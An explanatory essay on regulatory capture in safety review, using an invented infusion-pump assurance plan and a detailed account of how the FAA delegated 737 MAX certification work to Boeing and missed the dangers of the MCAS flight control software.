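# Regulatory capture when reviewers help developers design safety assurance plans

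## What is an assurance plan, and what would capture of its reviewer look like?

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body that should check an industry comes to serve it instead. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied it in railways, trucking, airlines and banking, where regulators set prices or decide who may enter a market. Safety review of new technology raises a narrower version of this concern. Before an airline can fly a new aircraft, or in some cases before a company releases a powerful AI model, an outside reviewer examines whether it is safe enough. That review tends to go better if the reviewer and the developer agree beforehand on what the developer has to show and how. They therefore start talking early, sometimes years before the product is finished, and the reviewer must eventually judge a developer it has worked with for a long time.

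An assurance plan is an agreed list of the claims the developer must show to be true, the tests and analyses that will show them, and the people who will judge the results. In aviation, this document is called a certification plan.

### A plan for one pump

In an invented example, a company is building a pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein, and a national regulator must approve it. The company's assurance plan contains one claim: if the pump's flow sensor fails, no patient receives more than 110% of the dose the nurse set. The plan includes two tests of this claim. In the bench test, engineers unplug the sensor mid-infusion 300 times and measure how much of the drug comes out. In the ward test, 30 nurses who have never used the pump respond to its alarm in a mock hospital room. The pump passes if there is no overdose in either test, and Maria Lund, an engineer on the regulator's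 staff, judges whether it has passed.

Later the company will write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company might argue that sensor failure is the only single fault that can cause an overdose, that the bench test shows the pump stops itself when the sensor fails, and that the ward test shows nurses do not restart it wrongly. It would then conclude that the pump is safe enough for adult wards.

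Whoever writes the plan decides much of this before anyone runs a test. Suppose all 300 bench runs pass. If the true chance of an overdose per run is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 1%. So a perfect score is compatible with an overdose in one of every hundred sensor failures. Ruling out one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 runs. Choosing 300 runs is cheaper and involves no cheating. The first premise matters even more. If a software fault can also cause an overdose but isn't on the list, the pump can pass both tests and still kill someone.

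### From a comment to a delegated finding

In an arm's-length review, the company writes the plan alone, runs the tests, and gives Lund the results with the finished pump. She then says yes or no. Several other arrangements involve her more deeply.

Lund can comment on a draft. She might write that 300 runs seem too few, but the company is free to ignore her advice, and she has promised nothing. She can go further and agree to the plan, by signature or in a minuted meeting. If she then decides after the tests that 300 runs were too few, she has to go back on her word, and the company can fairly complain. She can also write part of the plan. If nobody at the company understands how nurses behave under pressure, for example, she might design the mock ward herself. She would then be partly judging her own work when the results arrive. Auditors call this risk a self-review threat, and psychologists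 study a related effect called escalation of commitment. Finally, the regulator can delegate the finding itself to an employee of the pump company whom it has approved for the purpose. That employee watches the tests and signs on the regulator's behalf that the pump has passed.

Co-design means the reviewer helps choose or write the claims, tests or arguments that it will later judge. Writing part of the plan is co-design. Agreeing to the plan usually counts too, because a reviewer who can withhold agreement influences what goes into it. Whether commenting on the plan counts is less clear, and depends on how free the company feels to ignore the comments.

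Delegation is separate from helping to write the plan. A regulator delegates when it lets people outside it exercise its legal authority. It could delegate every finding under a plan it wrote alone, or write half the plan and make every finding itself. In practice, early agreement and delegation often occur together, as they did in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but they can fail in different ways, so it helps to distinguish them.

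Without early agreement, Lund could refuse the pump after the factory has tooled up, over a test she could have requested two years before. The company would then have to pay for a redesign and would lose the sales in between. Early agreement also helps the regulator. While the pump is still a drawing, Lund can ask for a second sensor at almost no cost, but later she can only approve or refuse a product that hospitals are waiting for. She also learns how the pump works. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, accept for this reason that some industry participation in policymaking is inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of the industry. Closeness alone therefore can't be the sign of capture, because nearly every competent review would then count as captured.

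### What scholars mean by capture

Most modern work on regulatory capture goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation, and that the design and operation of the rules mainly benefit that industry. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. In one of his examples, from the early 1930s, railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The phrase "regulatory capture" has long been associated with Stigler, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*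 that he never used it in the article.

Stigler's industries mostly wanted more regulation because it kept competitors out, whereas the pump company wants less, with fewer runs and an easier pass mark. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this corrosive capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened below what the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend. This is the kind of capture relevant to safety review.

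They also object that Stigler inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Almost any policy benefits somebody, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. The objection is strong in the case of the pump, because approval benefits the company whether Lund was captured or scrupulous, and so the benefit isn't evidence of either.

In place of that, Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture:

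- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Neither a motive nor a result that suits the industry is enough to show capture. They acknowledge that this is a high bar and expect to miss some real cases, but they prefer that to seeing capture behind every failure. They find proof of industry action and intent elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the old US airline regulator that they think comes closest to meeting all three requirements. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from the regulation, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely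 new regime. A reviewer who lets a developer cut 3,000 bench runs to 300 as a favour may well be weakly captured, since 300 runs will still catch a very bad pump.

The first requirement seems hard to meet because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, in the online magazine ProMarket, suggests taking it from statutes, so that capture means a departure from statutory intent toward what the industry wants. This approach is rough, but it works fairly well for safety review because the law usually states what a device or an aircraft has to achieve, so neither the company nor its critics choose the standard.

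Intent is a worse problem when the reviewer and the developer have worked side by side for years. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how regulators can drift toward an industry's view without bribes or promised jobs. They are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people in their social circle. He recounts a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up the new US consumer finance agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, but the person worked for the bank's regulator and replied, "No, I'm one of you."

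Kwak's evidence is more suggestive than direct. Much of it comes from laboratory games and field studies, such as one of trainee officers in the Swiss army, who trusted members of their own platoon more than others even though platoons were assigned at random. None of the people studied were regulators. Kwak concedes that in most real cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, and that cultural capture may not meet the strict definition. Carpenter and Moss hold it to the same three requirements as any other kind of capture, so if Lund eats lunch with the pump's engineers for two years and ends up seeing the pump as they do, that is capture only if the company set out to bring it about.

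Whether anyone planned the lunches makes no difference to the patient. A question about early planning therefore needs the wider definition of regulatory capture, which occurs when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those it reviews instead of the public's, through their influence and whether or not anyone intends it. Proof of intent makes the charge more serious but isn't required. Dropping the intent requirement makes false diagnoses easier, which is what worried Carpenter and Moss, so the other requirements have to do more to rule them out.

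A reviewer can also be captured by depending on the developer for facts, framing or access, which is called information capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. They divide information capture into agenda-setting (steering which problems and measures get attention), information management (sharing selectively, withholding or misleading) and information overload. When they interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024, agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, including the industry's ability to establish default standards and metrics, and information management came up in nine. Most interviewees did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at that point, so the counts reflect worries about influence rather than findings of capture.

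For an assurance plan, agenda-setting is probably the form of capture to watch for most closely. A company that proposes sensor failure as the hazard has decided what Lund will think about for the next two years, even if everything it tells her about the sensor is true.

More recent writing on AI uses "capture" even more broadly. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues sort 27 mechanisms of capture into five categories and find 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, but tactics can fail, and it expressly does not try to measure how far capture occurs.

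### Four things that look like capture

Suppose the regulator approves the pump and a patient dies of an overdose. The death alone would not prove that Lund was too close to the company, though people will say she was and they may be right. Kwak warns that in financial regulation a bad outcome does not prove a bad decision, because regulators decide under uncertainty, and the same applies here. Four other explanations could account for the death, and each should leave different evidence.

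| Explanation | In the case of the pump | What to look for in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Deception by the firm | The company saw overdoses in its own trials and left them out of the file | Company papers contain a material fact that the reviewer's file lacks, though the reviewer asked for it or had a right to it |
| Lack of staff | Lund had forty devices to review and never opened the test data | Unread files, backlogs and skipped checks, for distant firms as much as for close ones |
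| Lack of expertise | Lund read everything but did not know enough about software to notice the missing fault | The reviewer had the material and the time; a specialist finds the flaw in the same file |
| Honest error | Lund and outside specialists all thought the software fault impossible | Disinterested experts judged it the same way at the time; the reviewer's mistakes fall in both directions, and it changes course when new evidence arrives |
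| Capture | Lund knew of the software fault, could have pursued it, and dropped it after the company objected | The reviewer had the fact, the time and the skill; its position moved toward the firm after contact with the firm, without new evidence, and often against its own staff's advice |

Real cases will mix capture, deception and underfunding. Wei and colleagues count false or withheld information as a mechanism of capture, and list an underfunded agency among its possible outcomes. That makes sense for mapping industry power but is less helpful for judging a reviewer. A reviewer whom the firm has deceived may be entirely loyal to the public, and she needs access to the raw data, not more distance from the engineers. If her agency is underfunded, it matters who caused the shortfall. If the industry lobbied for a budget cut, the legislature may be captured while the reviewer is merely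 overworked.

Deception also works better on a reviewer who has stopped asking questions. If the file in Lund's own office contained a discrepancy and she let it pass, the company's lie explains only part of the failure. Lack of expertise also overlaps with information capture. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley on agencies that act in good faith but depend on firms for information and lack the means to review it sceptically. A rough way to distinguish the two is to see how the reviewer responds when an outsider offers help. A reviewer who only lacks knowledge has good reason to accept, while one who has absorbed the company's view is more likely to treat the outsider as a threat to the schedule.

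Co-design can make capture harder to find. When the two sides agree on a plan early, the reviewer may have given way years before the approval. If Lund wanted 3,000 runs in the first draft but signed for 300, her final decision will look impeccable because she applies the agreed pass mark exactly. Any evidence of capture will be in the letters and minutes from between the drafts.

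## How did Boeing employees come to certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf?

Under US law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new aircraft design meets safety standards before it issues a type certificate, the approval a design needs before airlines can fly it. Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the US Code lets the head of the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate, and even the issuing of the certificate, to "a qualified private person" or an employee whom that person supervises. The FAA can withdraw the delegation at any time and for any reason. In the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Democratic staff argue that the power to delegate does not reduce the FAA's own duty to determine whether a design complies.

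In certification, the manufacturer shows compliance by producing tests and analyses, and the FAA finds compliance by judging that they are good enough. An authorized representative is a company employee who makes that judgement for the FAA. So when the FAA delegates a finding to Boeing, Boeing employees both produce the evidence and judge whether it is good enough.

### Why the FAA delegates

Delegation is much older than Boeing's present arrangement. The federal government has used private inspectors since at least 1927, according to the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the current system. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began appointing individual engineers, factory inspectors and pilot examiners. In the 1950s the government began delegating to whole organisations as well, starting with makers of small aeroplanes, engines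 and propellers. It later let repair stations and airlines approve their own alterations and repairs.

The FAA argued in 2005 that it could not keep up with its certification work without delegating some of it. Congress's audit office had reported in 1993 that this work had grown fivefold in 50 years. Delegating routine approvals freed FAA engineers to work on matters that posed a greater safety risk. The agency also claimed that approvals by delegated organisations were as good as its own, but it cited its experience of running the programmes rather than a comparison of results.

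Manufacturers' engineers also know things about their products that a regulator doesn't. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accept that aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason, even in their highly critical report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An engineer who has worked on one family of fuel pumps for 15 years will probably notice a bad test of those pumps sooner than a government engineer who covers several aircraft.

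From 2010 to 2018, US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger fatality. It would be hard to argue from that safety record that delegation itself is reckless.

It is weaker evidence about the 2005 programme, because most airliners flying in those years had received their certificates under older arrangements. Boeing developed the 787 and the 737 MAX under the new programme, and the FAA grounded both. Two aircraft are a small sample, though, and the committee concedes that delegation does not explain everything that went wrong with them.

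### From single engineers to a company unit

Before 2005, the FAA delegated certification work mainly to individuals. A new programme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), shifted much of that delegation to companies. The FAA authorizes a company, called the ODA holder, and a group of the company's employees, called the ODA unit, does the work on the FAA's behalf. The rule that created the programme took effect in November 2005, and the FAA had the programme fully in place four years later.

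| | Individual designee | Boeing authorized representative under ODA |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The FAA, usually for a year at a time | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
| Who pays | The employer, or clients if the designee is a consultant | Boeing |
| Who supervises the FAA work | An FAA advisor with similar expertise | Boeing's ODA managers, while the FAA oversees the unit as a system |
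| Route to the FAA | Regular contact with the advisor | Through Boeing managers and advisors |

Manufacturers had already employed and paid many of the individual designees who judged their designs. The larger change was in who chose the reviewers and whom they could talk to. One former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the old designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," he said. The check could be slow, however, as when FAA officials became concerned about one individual designee's work in 1997 but he kept his authority until January 2001.

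The FAA insisted that ODA was not self-certification. In law, a representative doing FAA work is distinct from the employer and acts independently of it. ODA holders also had to audit themselves and prevent anyone from interfering with the unit. But the FAA accepted a layer of Boeing staff between the representatives and its own specialists, partly to save time by reducing enquiries from individual representatives. Mike Dostert, an FAA engineer, told Senate staff that Boeing required representatives to get permission before contacting the agency. This arrangement can clearly lead to information capture.

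Manufacturers helped design the system. An industry advisory group began work on it in 1993 at the FAA's request, and one member of the advisory committee, GE Aircraft Engines, later told the agency it was satisfying to see the spirit of its recommendations intact. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2005) called the final rule "a win-win situation for both the FAA and industry". Of the 36 commenters on the proposal, 11 generally supported it and 14 opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions with members at the FAA. One of the unions, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, predicted that less specific technical oversight would eventually lower safety. The FAA replied that safety would improve because its staff could concentrate on more critical tasks.

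Industry's part in running the programme grew after that. In 2012 an advisory committee co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing employee recommended fuller use of delegation. From 2016 the FAA and manufacturers scored the programme on measures they had chosen together. One aim was to "reduce FAA involvement in the critical path", the steps that hold up a project's schedule.

This resembles agenda-setting, but it is harder to call a departure from the statute, because Congress had allowed delegation for decades and in 2012 told the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification. Whether the agency gave up too much depends on how it handled particular plans and findings.

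### How a finding ends up with the company

For a large project, Boeing writes dozens of certification plans proposing how it will show compliance. The FAA reviews each plan, accepts it or asks for changes, and decides which findings to keep and which to delegate. If a method is contentious, the agency can set it out in an issue paper, and its specialists say whether they agree. Boeing then produces the tests and analyses. An FAA engineer judges the results if the agency kept the finding; otherwise, an authorized representative does. The FAA is supposed to review the representatives' work according to risk before it issues the type certificate.

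The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk designs and keep whatever was safety-critical or new, but on the MAX it delegated more and more. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, whose figures both congressional committees use, the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. By February 2017, a month before certification, Boeing had all 91, including those that covered MCAS, the flight control software later implicated in both crashes. Some of that growth may have been sensible, since a part that looks novel in 2013 can look routine three years later, but it is hard to believe that this was true of every plan.

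The FAA also delegated part of the planning. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators commissioned by the FAA after the crashes, reported that the agency had initially let Boeing's ODA accept about 40% of the MAX certification plans. The panel did not think this was widespread at the FAA, though it had not examined other companies exhaustively. Boeing employees both write and accept such a plan. In the pump example, Maria Lund would neither write the plan nor sign it, and she might not examine the 300 bench runs closely until after someone at the company had approved them.

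FAA acceptance did not guarantee much either. In February 2016 an authorized representative complained in an internal email that some Boeing groups described their route to certification in great detail while others gave no detail. The representative had "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting (or rejecting)".

### Forty-five overseers and 1,500 representatives

A single FAA office in Seattle, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, supervised Boeing's ODA. In October 2019 the international panel counted 45 employees there and about 1,500 Boeing representatives, or one FAA employee for every 33 representatives. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, about one for every 62 representatives, and six of those engineers were senior. The inspector general counted 42 employees in 2020. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, such as the 737 or the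 787, and some were new engineers with limited experience.

The ratio needs careful interpretation because the office was never meant to check each representative's work; ODA relies on checking the company's procedures. But the office's engineers also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated, and in 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that they still struggled to balance this work with oversight. The inspector general's 2015 audit had found that the FAA lacked a proper way to decide how many people ODA oversight needed, and that the oversight often identified paperwork errors instead of serious risks.

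By the tests for telling capture from other failures, this looks first of all like a staff shortage. But a shortage gives the agency a reason to delegate, and engineers who delegate work learn less about the aircraft. The international panel suspected that this had happened on the MAX, where the office's engineers may have been too little involved to gain the technical insight needed to assess compliance.

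### Pressure on both sides

By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement cases and investigations open against Boeing. Most concerned known problems that the company had failed to fix or had reported late, including millions of misshapen fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. A settlement covering all 13 took effect on 1 January 2016. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million over five years if it broke the terms. It also agreed that the holders of the top two posts in its ODA "will not advocate" for the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says the investigations had found ODA staff representing Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's. The ban on advocacy fits that account, because the FAA had little reason to forbid something nobody had seen. However, the ban applied only to the two managers and did not change the position of the representatives under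 them.

Boeing surveyed its ODA members in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. More than 520 took part, about a third of the 1,500 members in later counts. Among respondents, 39%, or roughly 200 people, reported potential undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. In their comments, members blamed workload, schedules and the confusion of serving as both FAA representative and Boeing's own expert.

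Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, answered at a hearing in October 2019 that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. His chief engineer added that Boeing trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's response and agreed with it. Yet 29% in the same survey worried about the consequences of reporting, and knowing the procedure doesn't help people much if they are afraid to use it. The survey measured how people felt and doesn't show that anyone approved a design they believed unsafe. Some may also have kept quiet because their employer ran the survey.

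In November 2018, the FAA opened a formal compliance action over undue pressure on Boeing's ODA members, for reasons unrelated to the first MAX crash. It later rejected Boeing's response, and two further investigations followed in 2019 and 2020. Richard Kucera, a former engineer at the engine maker GE Aviation, described a similar problem there. He told Senate staff that he had to inspect engines for the FAA while also preparing the same engines to pass, which an auditor would call a self-review threat. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process in certifying the MAX, but that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure adequate independence, so the weakness was at least partly in the rules.

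The FAA's own employees reported pressure too. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the agency's 7,147 aviation safety staff, of whom 1,814 (about 25%) replied. Of those, 43% said the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. Among respondents from the Aircraft Certification Service, which approves designs, 54% said the same, and 56% thought external pressure interfered with safety decisions.

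Some answers were positive, with 69% of respondents saying they felt comfortable reporting safety concerns. The percentages can't represent the whole workforce, because three-quarters of the staff didn't respond and both crashes were still in the news. The more telling result is that the people closest to certification were more critical than other respondents.

### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

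A jet engine that breaks apart can throw fragments through the aircraft. In 1989 fragments from the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 cut the hydraulic lines to its controls, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. FAA rules require designers to minimise this hazard. When the FAA considered the risk to the rudder cable on the previous generation of the 737 in 1997, it warned Boeing that new engines or more thrust would require another review.

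The MAX had new, larger engines. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the rudder cable's design, and at least six specialists refused to concur with the issue paper that described it. A four-member oversight board took up the matter and called in four more engineers and two managers. In January 2017 this panel concluded that the method did not meet the regulation's minimum level of safety, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that the deciding authority had considered the recommendation and that the certification had followed all rules, orders and procedures. This reply closed the issue, against the advice of 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts.

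Much of this account comes from Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who sat on the board and was on the losing side. Neither MAX crash involved an engine breaking apart, so events have not shown who was right about the cable. Still, when the specialists raised an engineering objection to the assurance plan, they received an answer about procedure.

The second dispute concerned lightning protection on the 787. More than half of the aircraft is carbon fibre composite, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing originally put copper foil on part of the wing. The foil spread the current and heat of a strike to keep them from igniting the fuel inside. In late 2018 the company decided the foil was unnecessary. Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without it before seeking or receiving FAA approval. On 22 February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the change. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers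 reversed the decision on 1 March.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with the sequence. He told the committee's staff that manufacturers may build what they like at their own financial risk, so long as they deliver nothing the FAA has not approved, and Boeing delivered none of these aircraft before approval. Another FAA official thought Boeing was gaming the system, because by the time it told the agency about the change, it could point to delivery dates and to millions of dollars' worth of wings it would have to scrap. Early agreement is supposed to spare both sides an expensive refusal at the end, but Boeing built first, and the expense became an argument against refusing.

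In both disputes, the FAA had the facts and the expertise but decided in Boeing's favor against the advice of its own experts. FAA managers have the right to overrule their staff, and specialists can be too cautious, but these decisions fit the description of capture better than anything in the staffing figures. The fit is incomplete because Boeing's lightning appeal may have contained new evidence, though the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes none.

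Both disputes also began with decisions the FAA had kept, so taking findings back from Boeing would not have been enough to change the outcome. In the lightning case, FAA managers later delegated the system safety assessment to Boeing as well. An FAA employee objected in a memo of 27 June 2019 that they were doing so only because the agency could not keep up with the delivery schedule.

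## Why did the review of the 737 MAX miss the danger in its flight control software?

FAA specialists could object to the rudder cable and the lightning protection because they knew what Boeing was proposing. There was no comparable dispute before certification over the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the software that forced two 737 MAX aircraft into fatal dives. The FAA engineer who reviewed its safety assessment did not know how powerful it had become, and several of his colleagues fully understood how it worked only after the first crash.

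### How MCAS worked and how it failed

In 2011 Boeing needed to compete with a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus. It decided to fit the 737, a design from 1967, with larger engines that burned less fuel. The engines on the previous 737 hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing. When the nose was high, engine thrust tended to push it higher still, toward a stall, in which the wings lose lift and the aircraft falls. In one high-speed test turn, pilots also felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, but FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

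The aircraft had two sensors on the sides of its fuselage that measured the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It did this without any command from the pilots and could do it repeatedly. A single broken sensor could therefore make MCAS push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. In a later review, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser as safety issues, along with the crew's ability to recognise and respond to a failure.

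On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot in the spare seat realised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record that they had cut the power. The following day MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed within about six minutes, killing 157 people.

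The flight from Denpasar showed that a crew could recover, but that crew had a third pilot with no flying to do. For six years, people at Boeing had been asking how quickly two busy pilots would respond.

### What Boeing told the FAA in 2012 and 2013

Much of the chronology comes from a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general, DOT OIG (2020), and from documents that House staff obtained. In May 2012 Boeing gave the FAA a technical introduction to the MAX. Only two lines of text in the presentation's 482 slides mentioned MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing also indicated that MCAS would not activate often, so the FAA did not review it in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

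In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a flight simulator. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". The test used the original version of MCAS, which Boeing later made stronger. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, its customers or MAX pilots about the test.

The next year Boeing employees discussed how to describe the software. On 7 June 2013 one of them circulated minutes with a warning that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737. An authorized representative agreed with the plan, and the committee has no evidence that this person told the FAA.

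Boeing denies that it hid anything. Its chief counsel for regulatory affairs wrote to the committee in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had expressly called it new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators and that it is technically part of the speed trim system, but they object to what Boeing emphasized. Their objection is fair, because an accurate description can still lead a reviewer to look elsewhere, and the minutes record a commercial reason for describing MCAS as part of the speed trim system.

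The reason was that a new pilot training requirement could cost Boeing money. In December 2011 Boeing had signed a contract promising Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

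Boeing's early description of MCAS also influenced how closely the FAA later examined it. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, a panel appointed by the transportation secretary, wrote in its *Official Report* of January 2020 that the FAA relied on Boeing's early information when it accepted the MAX as an amendment to the existing 737 certificate. That decision confined the review to parts that were new or affected by changes. The FAA also relied on this information to decide which certification plans to keep and which to delegate to Boeing. The special committee says the FAA initially delegated 35 of 93 plans, a slightly larger share than the inspector general counted. By either count the agency kept most of them, so Boeing's delegated powers can't explain why the FAA knew so little about MCAS at this stage.

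### Four seconds or ten

How dangerous a failure is depends partly on how the pilots respond. Boeing assumed that they would respond to a false MCAS activation within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. Its engineers classed the failure as catastrophic if the response took more than ten seconds, because the pilots would no longer be able to regain control. Boeing had a simulator result in which the response took longer than that.

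One slow response from a company test pilot, who is likely to know the aircraft better than an airline crew, was a good reason to run more tests, though it didn't establish how long most pilots would take. The result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew of it, and none of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents.

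Boeing also considered giving pilots a warning light for MCAS. A design memo of November 2012 included a mock-up, and an internal email of May 2014 rated an MCAS failure as "minor" with a warning and "major" without one. The company decided to use the existing light for speed trim failures instead. A separate light might not have helped in the two crashes, because it would have come on when MCAS failed to activate and in both crashes MCAS activated wrongly, but pilots would have known from it that MCAS existed.

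*Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, a Seattle Times article in The Columbian, reports that another Boeing analysis rated a failed angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic. Boeing's analysts accepted the risk because they judged it extremely remote. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document, and the FAA never reviewed it because it was not on the list of documents the company had to submit. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS still dependent on one sensor.

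### The stronger version of 2016

Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, but during flight testing it found that the MAX also needed help to meet the FAA's stall requirements at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the two most senior managers on the programme approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing told the agency that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", and the FAA agreed. House staff could not determine whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request.

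Knowledge of the software was by then scattered on both sides.

| Who | What they knew about MCAS in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign | He knew it was getting stronger, but not that it used one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had produced the ten-second result |
| FAA test pilots | They knew Boeing had made it stronger |
| The FAA engineer reviewing its safety assessment | He did not know Boeing had made it stronger |
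| The FAA official who let Boeing take it out of the manual | He believed it was still as originally designed |
| Airline pilots, once the MAX entered service | Most did not know it existed |

The first row is surprising because the chief project engineer did not need to rely on Boeing's presentations to the FAA. He told House staff that he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers. Poor communication inside Boeing evidently explains some of what the FAA did not know, but it can't explain the June 2013 minutes.

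After the redesign, Boeing revised its hazard assessment but did not send it to the FAA. The revised assessment again classed a reaction time of more than ten seconds as catastrophic. According to House staff, the company did no new analyses of what would happen if one or more parts failed. During a test flight in June, MCAS worked against a pilot trying to trim the aircraft. An authorized representative raised concerns about this and about faulty sensor readings, but Boeing's test pilots discounted those concerns. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," then added that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

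The agreed plan should have been reopened after the redesign, because its original claims and tests concerned a weaker system. The FAA engineer assessing MCAS could hardly ask for this, since he did not know about the change. The plan did change as to who would judge the results. The FAA had at first kept the decision on MCAS, but this engineer recommended handing it to Boeing. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated the flight control and stabiliser plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

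In January 2017 Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables showing pilots how the MAX differed from the previous 737. The agency certified the aircraft on 8 March.

### What the FAA did between the crashes

The FAA learned much more after the Lion Air crash. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to give crews a procedure for a stabiliser that moves when it should not. Neither the order nor Boeing's bulletin to pilots the day before mentioned MCAS. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that in December the agency estimated the MAX fleet would have about 15 accidents over its service life if the software was not corrected. In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS, but never finalised it.

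Boeing proposed a new version of the software, and the FAA accepted the proposal and let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

This period matters to the question of capture because the FAA now had the basic facts. It may have believed that the emergency procedure would keep the aircraft safe for the few months a correction would take, since 15 accidents over the life of the whole fleet would mean far fewer in those months. But the procedure depended on pilots recognising the failure quickly. Boeing's simulator result gave a reason to doubt that they would, though there is no evidence that the FAA had seen it.

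### Where the investigators disagreed

All the investigators who examined the flight control software in detail concluded that the FAA's engineers did not properly understand it. They disagree about why, partly because their investigations had different aims.

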